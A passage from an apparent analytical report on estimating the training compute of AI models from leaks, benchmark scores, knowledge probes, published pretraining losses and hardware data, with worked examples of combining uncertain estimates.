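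> 6 × (3.4 × 10¹¹) × (3.6 × 10¹²) = 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The original PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM 2 would therefore have taken about three times as much compute despite having fewer parameters.

A Google spokesperson declined to comment on the numbers, but Google's public statements partly support them. Google had already said that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM and used "compute-optimal scaling", which means balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. By CNBC's figures, PaLM 2 had about 11 training tokens per parameter, up from 1.4 for PaLM. DeepMind's Chinchilla, an earlier attempt at the same balance, had about 20. CNBC had also reported before the launch that Google trained PaLM 2 on 100 languages, which Google later confirmed, so CNBC's sources evidently had accurate information.

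PaLM 2 came in four sizes, and CNBC didn't say which one had 340 billion parameters, though it was presumably the largest. CNBC also wrongly described tokens as "strings of words". If the documents counted words and the reporter treated them as tokens, the true token count would be about a third higher, at 4.8 trillion, and the compute estimate would rise to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. There is no sign that this happened, but nobody outside Google can check without seeing the documents.

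A single leak can also look like several. *PaLM 2 release* (2023), from the newsletter The Memo, lists both numbers as "confirmed by CNBC", but CNBC was the original source, and nobody had confirmed its report.

### GPT-3.5: a guess that looked like inside knowledge

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for writing computer code. Microsoft researchers posted the preprint on 26 October 2023. In a comparison with other models, it lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had never disclosed the number, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

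Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so the figure looked like an accidental disclosure. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* called it a "leak", in quotation marks, and suggested that OpenAI had distilled and compressed GPT-3 to make it faster and cheaper to run. The explanation was reasonable but added no evidence for the number. On the Hugging Face page for *CodeFusion*, one reader wondered whether the figure was a typo.

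The authors withdrew the *CODEFUSION* (2023) preprint four days after posting it. Their notice says that it contained "inappropriately sourced conjecture" about the size of ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5. They had taken the number from a single web article, which they had failed to cite. They had no direct knowledge of the model's size, though some people at Microsoft may well have known it. The team still presented the research at a conference that year, according to Microsoft's page for the paper.

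The withdrawal removes the only apparent evidence that GPT-3.5 had 20 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that the model had some other size. An analyst should therefore go back to whatever range seemed plausible before the preprint. For the same number of training tokens, a 20-billion-parameter model takes about a ninth as much compute to train as one with 175 billion. If OpenAI had distilled GPT-3.5 from a larger model, an analyst couldn't use GPT-3.5's size to infer the compute used to train the larger one.

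### Leaks about more recent models

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The estimate of the number of H100s relies partly on a third party's estimate. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the true values could lie outside them. At 40% utilization, training compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the low ends of both ranges and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the high ends.

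That range doesn't fit Epoch AI's own list of large models, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently based on its benchmark scores. Even the smallest cluster and shortest run in those ranges would produce a total that low only if utilization were about 21%. Either the hardware ranges are too high or the listed figure is too low, so anyone quoting an estimate for GPT-4.5 should say which kind of evidence it comes from.

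The March 2026 leak about Claude Mythos was unusually well confirmed but revealed almost nothing about compute. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that a configuration error at Anthropic made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, including draft announcements of the model. Anthropic acknowledged both the drafts and the model. According to The Decoder, the drafts described Mythos as "larger and more intelligent" than the company's Opus models and "very expensive" to serve. This description suggests that Mythos has more active parameters than the Opus models, but it doesn't include the number of active parameters or training tokens.

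Analysts therefore had to rely on other evidence. Ryan Greenblatt guessed around 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's total computing capacity. In December, Vladimir Nesov considered a hypothetical 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 probably shares its pretraining with Mythos, because Anthropic's published chart shows the same pretraining loss for both models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even after a leak that the developer confirmed, the two compute figures differ by more than a factor of 3.

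A genuine document can also contain a guess. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI sent investors the memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI knew its own capacity, 1.9 GW, but could only estimate Anthropic's. It also had a reason to choose a low figure, since it was telling investors it was "materially ahead" of its rival. Any error in OpenAI's guess carries over to Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips.

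Even when a source certainly knows the numbers, they may not describe an actual model. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. An analyst who used 200,000 as the chip count for DeepSeek's next model would be assuming 12.5 times as many Huawei chips as the company could get.

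## Inferring compute from benchmark scores

A developer that hides its chips, data and budget still publishes its model's benchmark scores, because good scores help sell the model. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an analyst can estimate a model's compute from the amount that usually produces such scores, a method called benchmark imputation. Epoch AI relied on it for seven of the 33 models it lists as above 10²⁵ FLOP, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and used it as part of the evidence for two more.

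### From a score to a compute estimate

The analyst starts with reference models of known training compute, such as Llama 3, and collects their scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses tests such as MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the reference models' scores. One way to write the curve is:

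> score = F + (C − F) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. F is the floor, the score a model would get by guessing, and C is the ceiling, the highest score a model can reach. The score is halfway between F and C when x equals m, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is flat at both ends because weak models can only guess and no model can score above 100%.

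To estimate the compute of an undisclosed model, the analyst solves the same equation for x:

> x = m + (1 ÷ a) × ln((score − F) ÷ (C − score))
>
> training compute = 10ˣ

Each benchmark gives a separate estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median. Suppose five benchmarks give 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 12 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The median is 3 × 10²⁵, while the average is 4.5 × 10²⁵ because of the one high result. Taking the median limits the effect of a single odd benchmark, but it doesn't correct an error that shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

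For its 2024 estimates, Epoch AI also restricted the reference set to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve based on old models would overestimate the compute of new ones. Epoch AI thought the models with undisclosed compute were probably more efficient than Llama 3, so the restriction may have removed only part of the bias.

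### How much a few points change the estimate

In Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. A difference of 6 points is half of that, so it changes the estimate by:

> 10^(6 ÷ 12) = 3.2

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so 6 points is about 12 questions. Developers can gain or lose a few points by changing the prompt's wording or other test settings, and a single point changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.2.

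On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute, so the same 6-point difference would change an estimate by a factor of only 2.3. But Denain found that scores on this test are scattered much more widely around the trend, which cancels at least some of the advantage.

The sensitivity gets far worse near the ceiling. The table uses a curve that runs from 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions, to 100%. At its steepest, the curve rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

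| Change in score | Change in the compute estimate |
|---|---|
| 62% to 64% | 1.5 times |
| 80% to 82% | 1.7 times |
| 90% to 92% | 2.5 times |
| 95% to 97% | 7.0 times |
| 97% to 99% | 57 times |

At a score of 97%, a couple of lucky guesses can raise the estimate by more than the difference in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok 4. At 100%, the formula gives no estimate, because any sufficiently large amount of compute would fit.

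The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. In the original version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors, so a perfect model would have scored about 57%. An analyst who assumed a maximum of 100% would have placed a model scoring 54% in the middle of the curve, when it was nearly at the top. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score as one (*Included benchmarks*).

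Harder tests don't fully solve the problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) lists MMLU and even the newer, much harder Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks on which the best models are approaching the maximum score. Analysts can switch to newer tests, but many of the models with known compute are older and may score close to zero on them, which leaves the curve without useful reference points. Denain found the same problem with low scores on GPQA Diamond, where most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format.

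### Epoch AI's test of the method

To measure the error, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the reference set, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the compute of the removed models. It did this for individual models and for the Llama 3 family as a group.

| Removed from the reference set | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
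| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

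The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that estimate were off by a factor of 5.0, the true value would be 7.6 × 10²⁴ or 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B depends heavily on which other models are in the reference set. It is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with smaller models from the same family included and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without them, although the 405B model's own scores are the same.

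The test may understate the error for models with undisclosed compute. It covers only a few models, all from developers that disclosed enough to calculate the compute. Companies that hide their compute usually hide their training methods too, so outsiders can't check that their models follow the same curve. DeepSeek-V2 departed from the curve, performing as well as reference models with 4.6 times its compute, and an analyst without DeepSeek's disclosures would have had no way to notice.

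The test was also easier than a real estimate. When Epoch AI removed only Llama 3.1 405B, the reference set still contained models that Meta had trained on similar data with similar methods. The set had no similarly related models for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. No model in the test exceeded 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so estimating compute for a larger model requires extending the curve beyond the range Epoch AI checked.

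### Why the estimates are usually too high

Better training methods are the main source of bias in these estimates. Denain notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 score higher than older models with the same compute. If such a model's compute were secret, inferring it from benchmark scores would produce an overestimate.

Distillation has a similar effect, so the estimate is too high if the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. It could be too low if the total includes that compute, because the scores reflect only part of what went into a very large teacher.

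Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A model that has memorised answers scores higher than it otherwise would, so the estimate of its compute is again too high. The estimate is too low if the reference models were trained on more of the questions than the model with undisclosed compute. Developers that carefully filter out test questions may therefore appear to have used less compute than they did.

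Post-training can raise scores without more pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but IT之家 reports that their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. An analyst who had only the scores would probably have concluded that Anthropic had increased pretraining compute each time.

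One way to allow for good post-training is to fit the curve to the best models at each level of compute instead of typical ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones to predict the scores a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Inverting their curve would give roughly the least pretraining compute that developers have needed to reach a given score. For a company with excellent post-training, that estimate may be more accurate than one from the average curve.

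The extra computation some models use when answering distorts these estimates the most. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss of 0.876, but its index score is only 137. Estimating pretraining compute from the scores would therefore rank o3 above GPT-4.5, although the losses suggest the opposite. Some of o3's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which adds training compute, but the amount can't be determined from the scores.

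A model can also score below its ability, for example because it refuses to answer or misreads the format, which makes the compute estimate too low. Most of the other biases raise the estimate, especially for recent models from leading companies.

### Models without an estimate, and how quickly the curve ages

Epoch AI declined to impute training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro because, like o1, it uses extra computation when answering. It also gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the others being imputed, and better methods would have made its compute look higher than it was. Epoch AI judged only that Gemini 2.0 Pro was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, since it did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had enough hardware. However, Epoch AI apparently did impute a figure for GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month as Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the same objection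 applies to that figure.

Epoch AI's treatment of GPT-4.1 is also questionable. It lists the model as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, partly because GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4.5. But a later model can outperform an earlier one with less compute, which is why Epoch AI didn't impute Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had more hardware by then, but that means only that OpenAI could have done a large run.

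Video models had no standard benchmarks from which to infer compute, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Because users preferred the newer models' videos and both companies had plenty of hardware, Epoch AI judged that the two models probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This kind of comparison can indicate whether a model is above or below a threshold, but it can't provide a specific compute estimate.

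How quickly a reference set becomes outdated depends on how fast training methods improve, and estimates of that rate vary widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* discusses the "densing law", a proposed trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every 3.5 months. If the number of training tokens stayed the same, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 11 a year. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, argues for a much faster rate. Its average was still a factor of 44 a year after some models suspected of driving the result were left out. The table also includes a factor of 3 a year for comparison.

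| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a score | Overestimate with a six-month-old reference set | Overestimate after a year | Time until the overestimate reaches 2.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 months |
| 11 times | 3.3 times | 11 times | 4 months |
| 44 times | 6.6 times | 44 times | 2.5 months |

Even at the slowest rate, an aging reference set causes as much error within nine months as the method averaged in Epoch AI's test.

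The fastest rate is probably too high for this purpose. The post measures catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match an existing capability, and those developers may be learning from the outputs of stronger models. A company building the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. The post's rates also vary widely, from about 17 to 26 times a year at some capability levels to over 1,000 times at another.

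Li finds that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 2 points a month for models with the same number of parameters. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a curve that was six months old would give estimates ten times too high. The actual error would be smaller, because newer models of a given size often train on more tokens and so use more compute.

An analyst could correct for the age of the curve if developers published their own efficiency gains. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes a partial disclosure of this kind in the investor presentation for Anthropic's share listing. Co-founder Tom Brown explained that a "compute multiplier" of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. A slide showed the pretraining multiplier for code rising from July 2024 to October 2026, but the vertical axis had no numbers, and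 a footnote described the points as approximate and only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT called the chart empty of content, while a former Anthropic employee dismissed the footnote as standard legal wording.

The company's share offering also mentioned a more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency" between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. According to Infobae, that number measures revenue per unit of compute, not training efficiency, so dividing an imputed estimate by it would be a mistake.

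### Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

Ordinary benchmarks become less reliable guides to model size as better methods let smaller models solve the same problems. Tests of obscure facts may hold up better because a model can't work out, for example, the year a small museum opened and has to store that fact. Earlier research suggests that language models can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

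Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, built a test on this idea. It has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as founding dates and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size. If a model answered a question correctly and the next smaller one didn't, Li put it in the larger model's level. The last level holds questions that none of the six could answer.

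Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

> score = α × log₁₀(total parameters) + β

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

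The main advantage is that the line hardly moves over time. For models of the same size, scores rose by only about 0.1 points a month, a rise that Li couldn't distinguish from zero. A reference set for this test should therefore last much longer than one for GPQA Diamond.

The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and attracted wide attention on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems:

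- The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative result for a level to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This helped small models, which guess more often. It narrowed the gap between small and large models, so each additional point implied too many extra parameters.
- About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because two researchers or places shared a name.

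Correcting both reduced the estimates for the largest models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC warned against treating the lower number as correct. They saw the change as evidence that the estimates depend too much on the method. But the finding that scores barely change over time held in every check they tried.

Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li calculated that different reasonable choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Several of these choices fit the public models almost equally well, so the fit didn't show which one to trust for closed models.

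The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. At or above a trillion parameters, the line is fitted to public models of only two sizes, and Li says the uncertainty there is wider than the stated range.

Refusals lower the estimates. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth level, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Refusals probably also explain why the estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8.

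*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blog post, offers a rough check on those figures. It tested models on events from particular days to see when their knowledge ran out, and speculated that all the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards share one pretraining run. If so, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have the same number of parameters, and the difference between their estimates is entirely error. But the same cutoff date could also mean that Anthropic trained several models of different sizes on one dataset. Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5, another model in that group, fits the second explanation better.

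Even a perfect parameter count wouldn't give the training compute. For mixture-of-experts models, the test scores follow the total number of parameters more closely than the number of active ones, but the counting formula needs active parameters. It also needs the number of training tokens. Li's range for Grok-3 is 642 billion to 6.6 trillion total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and the leaked figures for GPT-4 imply about 16%. With those shares and 15 to 36 trillion tokens, the lowest and highest results are:

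> 6 × (6.42 × 10¹¹ × 0.055) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> 6 × (6.6 × 10¹² × 0.16) × (3.6 × 10¹³) = 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The results span a factor of about 70, and the highest is half of Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap could mean that Grok-3 used a larger share of its parameters or more tokens than assumed, or that one of the two outside estimates is wrong, but the factual test can't show which.

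### Published pretraining losses

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, and lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually come next. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 40%.

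On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, gave about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. Anthropic followed on 4 December with a curve starting at Claude 1. According to 机器之心, the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model has a much lower loss than the others.

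These loss figures avoid two of the biggest problems with benchmarks. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and letting a model reason before answering doesn't change it either. The nearly identical losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also support SemiAnalysis's claim that all three use the same base model, though they don't prove it.

When one developer trains models of different sizes with the same data and methods, loss falls with compute along a fairly predictable curve:

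> loss = E + A × compute^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody knows its value for OpenAI's data, as Pachocki acknowledges, and the conversion from loss to compute depends heavily on it. For example, if b is 0.15, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.80 would take 3.8 times as much compute if E is 0.3, 8 times as much if E is 0.5, and 19 times as much if E is 0.6.

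OpenAI's methods also changed. thezvi points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If pretraining methods improved in that time, OpenAI could have reached the same loss with much less compute. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed. So outsiders can't work out total compute from the loss, even for one company, unless they also know how efficient its methods were.

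Comparing companies is harder because they measure loss on different text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Code is often repetitive and easier to predict than prose, so a model with a loss of 0.8 on code could be worse than one with a loss of 1.5 on novels. A model trained on similar code would also do better on OpenAI's test than one that spent the same compute on other text. Anthropic uses different data and units, so according to Faisal, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights.

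Loss also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but the same text contains fewer of them. Suppose one company's tokens average 4 bytes and its model's loss is 0.80 per token, while another's average 4.4 bytes and its model's loss is 0.88. Both losses equal 0.20 per byte, so the models predict text equally well despite the 10% difference in loss per token. OpenAI began dividing text differently with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the company's chart may not correct for this.

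Microsoft has made the only direct comparison across companies so far. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private sample and got a loss of 0.819, which it described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both companies divide text into tokens the same way, so the losses are comparable. But Microsoft may have used different data and less efficient methods, so similar losses don't mean the two models took similar amounts of compute.

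Microsoft suggested that companies report loss per byte on shared test sets. That would help analysts estimate compute if they also had losses on the same sets for models with known compute. Llama 3.1 405B is a good candidate because anyone can download it and measure its loss on a new text. Analysts could then fit a curve of loss against compute, as they now do with benchmark scores, but without the distortions from post-training and extra computation when answering. A company with more efficient pretraining would still appear to have used more compute than it did.

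## Combining the evidence and stating the uncertainty

Analysts often have more than one estimate of a model's training compute, such as one from its hardware and another from its benchmark scores. If the estimates rest on different evidence, combining them is usually more accurate than choosing one, because their errors partly cancel.

### Weighting two estimates

Suppose the hardware evidence points to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP within a factor of 3, and the benchmark scores point to 6 × 10²⁵ within a factor of 5. Because the errors are factors, the analyst should average the logarithms, and should give the more precise estimate more weight. The standard weight is the inverse of the variance, a measure of how widely an estimate could miss. For an estimate that is accurate within a factor of k, the variance on a log scale is proportional to (log k)², so:

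> weight = 1 ÷ (log k)²

With base-10 logarithms, the hardware estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.477² = 4.39 and the benchmark estimate gets 1 ÷ 0.699² = 2.05. Those are 68% and 32% of the total, which gives:

> (3 × 10²⁵)^0.68 × (6 × 10²⁵)^0.32 = 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP
>
> log k = 1 ÷ √(4.39 + 2.05) = 0.394, so k = 2.5

The combined 90% range is 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware evidence alone gave an upper end of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the benchmark scores mainly helped rule out the lowest values.

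Before combining estimates, the analyst should check that they are compatible. If both ranges are right and the errors are independent, these two estimates should be within a factor of 7 of each other nine times in ten. They differ by a factor of 2, so they are compatible. The check is needed because the combined estimate's uncertainty, a factor of 2.5, depends only on the widths of the two ranges and not on how far apart the estimates are. If the benchmark estimate had been 3 × 10²⁷, the same formula would have given 1.3 × 10²⁶ within a factor of 2.5, which is outside both original ranges. When the gap is that large, at least one range must be wrong, and the analyst should look for the mistake instead of averaging.

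The formula also assumes that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* includes two cases where that wasn't true. Google doesn't sell its TPU chips, so the study estimated what a TPU v4 costs Google from the manufacturing cost ($2,203) and from the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip ($12,119). The first was too low because it left out research and development, and the second was too high because it included a markup. The true cost was probably between them, so the study weighted them equally on a log scale and got about $5,200. In the second case, cloud rental prices gave training costs about twice as high on average as the study's calculation from hardware prices and electricity. Large developers often pay less than the advertised rental price, so the study recommended using the hardware calculation wherever possible instead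 of averaging the two.

### When both estimates share an assumption

Combining two estimates helps much less if both depend on the same uncertain input, such as the leaked compute figure for GPT-4. If that figure is 50% too high, both estimates are 50% too high, and averaging them can't remove the error.

An analyst can allow for this by taking the shared uncertainty out of both ranges, combining what is left and then adding the shared part back. Suppose the shared input is accurate within a factor of 2, whose logarithm is 0.301:

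> Hardware: 0.477² − 0.301² = 0.137
>
> Benchmarks: 0.699² − 0.301² = 0.398
>
> Combined: 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 0.137 + 1 ÷ 0.398) = 0.102
>
> With the shared part: √(0.102 + 0.301²) = 0.439, so k = 2.7

| Uncertainty in the shared input | Combined estimate (FLOP) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Within a factor of 2.5 |
| Factor of 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Within a factor of 2.7 |
| Factor of 2.5 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Within a factor of 2.9 |
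| Factor of 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Within a factor of 3 |

In the last row, all of the hardware estimate's uncertainty comes from the shared input. The benchmark estimate has the same error plus others of its own, so including it doesn't make the combined estimate more precise.

Shared inputs can be hard to spot. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* often worked out a model's chip-hours by dividing its training compute by the speed of the chips, then used the chip-hours to calculate the cost. An analyst who converts one of those costs back into FLOP will get roughly the compute figure the study started with, so the match is not independent evidence for that figure.

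### Adding a limit to an estimate

Sometimes the extra evidence is a limit, such as a developer's statement that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An analyst who trusts the developer can discard the part of the range that breaks the limit. For example, an estimate of 7 × 10²⁵ within a factor of 3 has about a 30% chance of being above 10²⁶. Discarding those values lowers the middle estimate by almost a quarter, to 5.4 × 10²⁵, even though the original figure was already below the limit. The 90% range becomes 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁵.

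### Simulating all the inputs together

A single estimate also combines several uncertain inputs. The simplest way to get a range is to multiply all the lowest values, then all the highest. The table shows this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, using Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the running time, and the typical range for utilization. The middle column uses the midpoint of each range on a log scale.

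| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Running time | 90 days | 122 days | 165 days |
| Utilization | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |

The range in the bottom row is too wide for a 90% range. Epoch AI gives the 10th and 90th percentiles for the number of chips and the number of days, so each has a one-in-ten chance of being below its low value. If the same is true of utilization and the three are independent, all three will be below their low values in only one case in a thousand.

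A simulation avoids this problem. The analyst's software draws a random value for each input, with values near the middle more likely, and multiplies them to get one possible total. It repeats this many thousands of times and takes the middle 90% of the totals as the 90% range. Analysts usually draw from a log-normal distribution, in which the input's logarithm follows a bell curve. For GPT-4.5, the simulation gives a 90% range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.6 × 10²⁶ within a factor of 2.2. The wider range in the table covers about 97% of the totals.

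The inputs may not be independent. For example, a developer with a fixed amount of training to do would need less time on a larger cluster. If the chip count and the running time have a correlation of −0.5, the range for GPT-4.5 narrows to a factor of 1.8. If one exaggerated report has inflated both, so that the correlation is +0.5, the range widens to a factor of 2.5. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, gives the right range only if all the inputs rise and fall together.

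For a simple product like this one, a formula gives the same answer as simulation. Simulation becomes more useful when the analyst has to add uncertain amounts as well as multiply them. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of their base models' compute, and that updates to GPT-4o took between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's. No simple formula gives the range for a total of such amounts. The quality of the result still depends on the ranges the analyst chose, however many times the software repeats the draw.

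### What the training-cost study found

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* used simulation to estimate the uncertainty in its cost estimates. For each input, it chose a 90% range based on real data. For example, in the three cases where the study had both prices, a complete server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the chips inside it, and another published breakdown implied about 1.4. The study used a wider range of 1.3 to 2.1 to allow for servers unlike the ones it had data on. It drew most inputs from log-normal distributions, but used normal distributions for utilization and for the rate at which hardware loses value.

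The table shows the resulting 90% ranges as multiples of the middle estimate. Training cost here means the hardware's loss of value during the run plus electricity.

| Cost | Nvidia and similar chips | Google's TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.2 to 4 times |
| Training cost | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

Chip prices and the number of chip-hours affected the results most. The study estimates that its chip-hour figures are accurate to within a factor of 3. This uncertainty also affects compute estimates, because chip-hours are the main input to the hardware formula.

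The study could check its results against reported costs for only two models. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B reported a rate that works out to $1.98 million for the final run. The study estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and $700,000 from hardware and electricity. The lower estimate was 2.8 times too low, but still within the stated range. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the final run's share of the project's budget was about $1.2 million, which is between the study's two estimates of $0.8 million and $1.99 million and also fits the stated ranges. Two models are far too few to show that a 90% range contains the true value 90% of the time.

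### GPT-4.5: two methods, two answers

For GPT-4.5, the hardware evidence gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. The list doesn't explain the GPT-4.5 figure separately, but it groups the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch AI imputed from benchmark scores. The GPT-4.5 figure very probably comes from the same method. The list dates from about June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so the model's database entry may have changed since then and is worth checking before quoting the figure.

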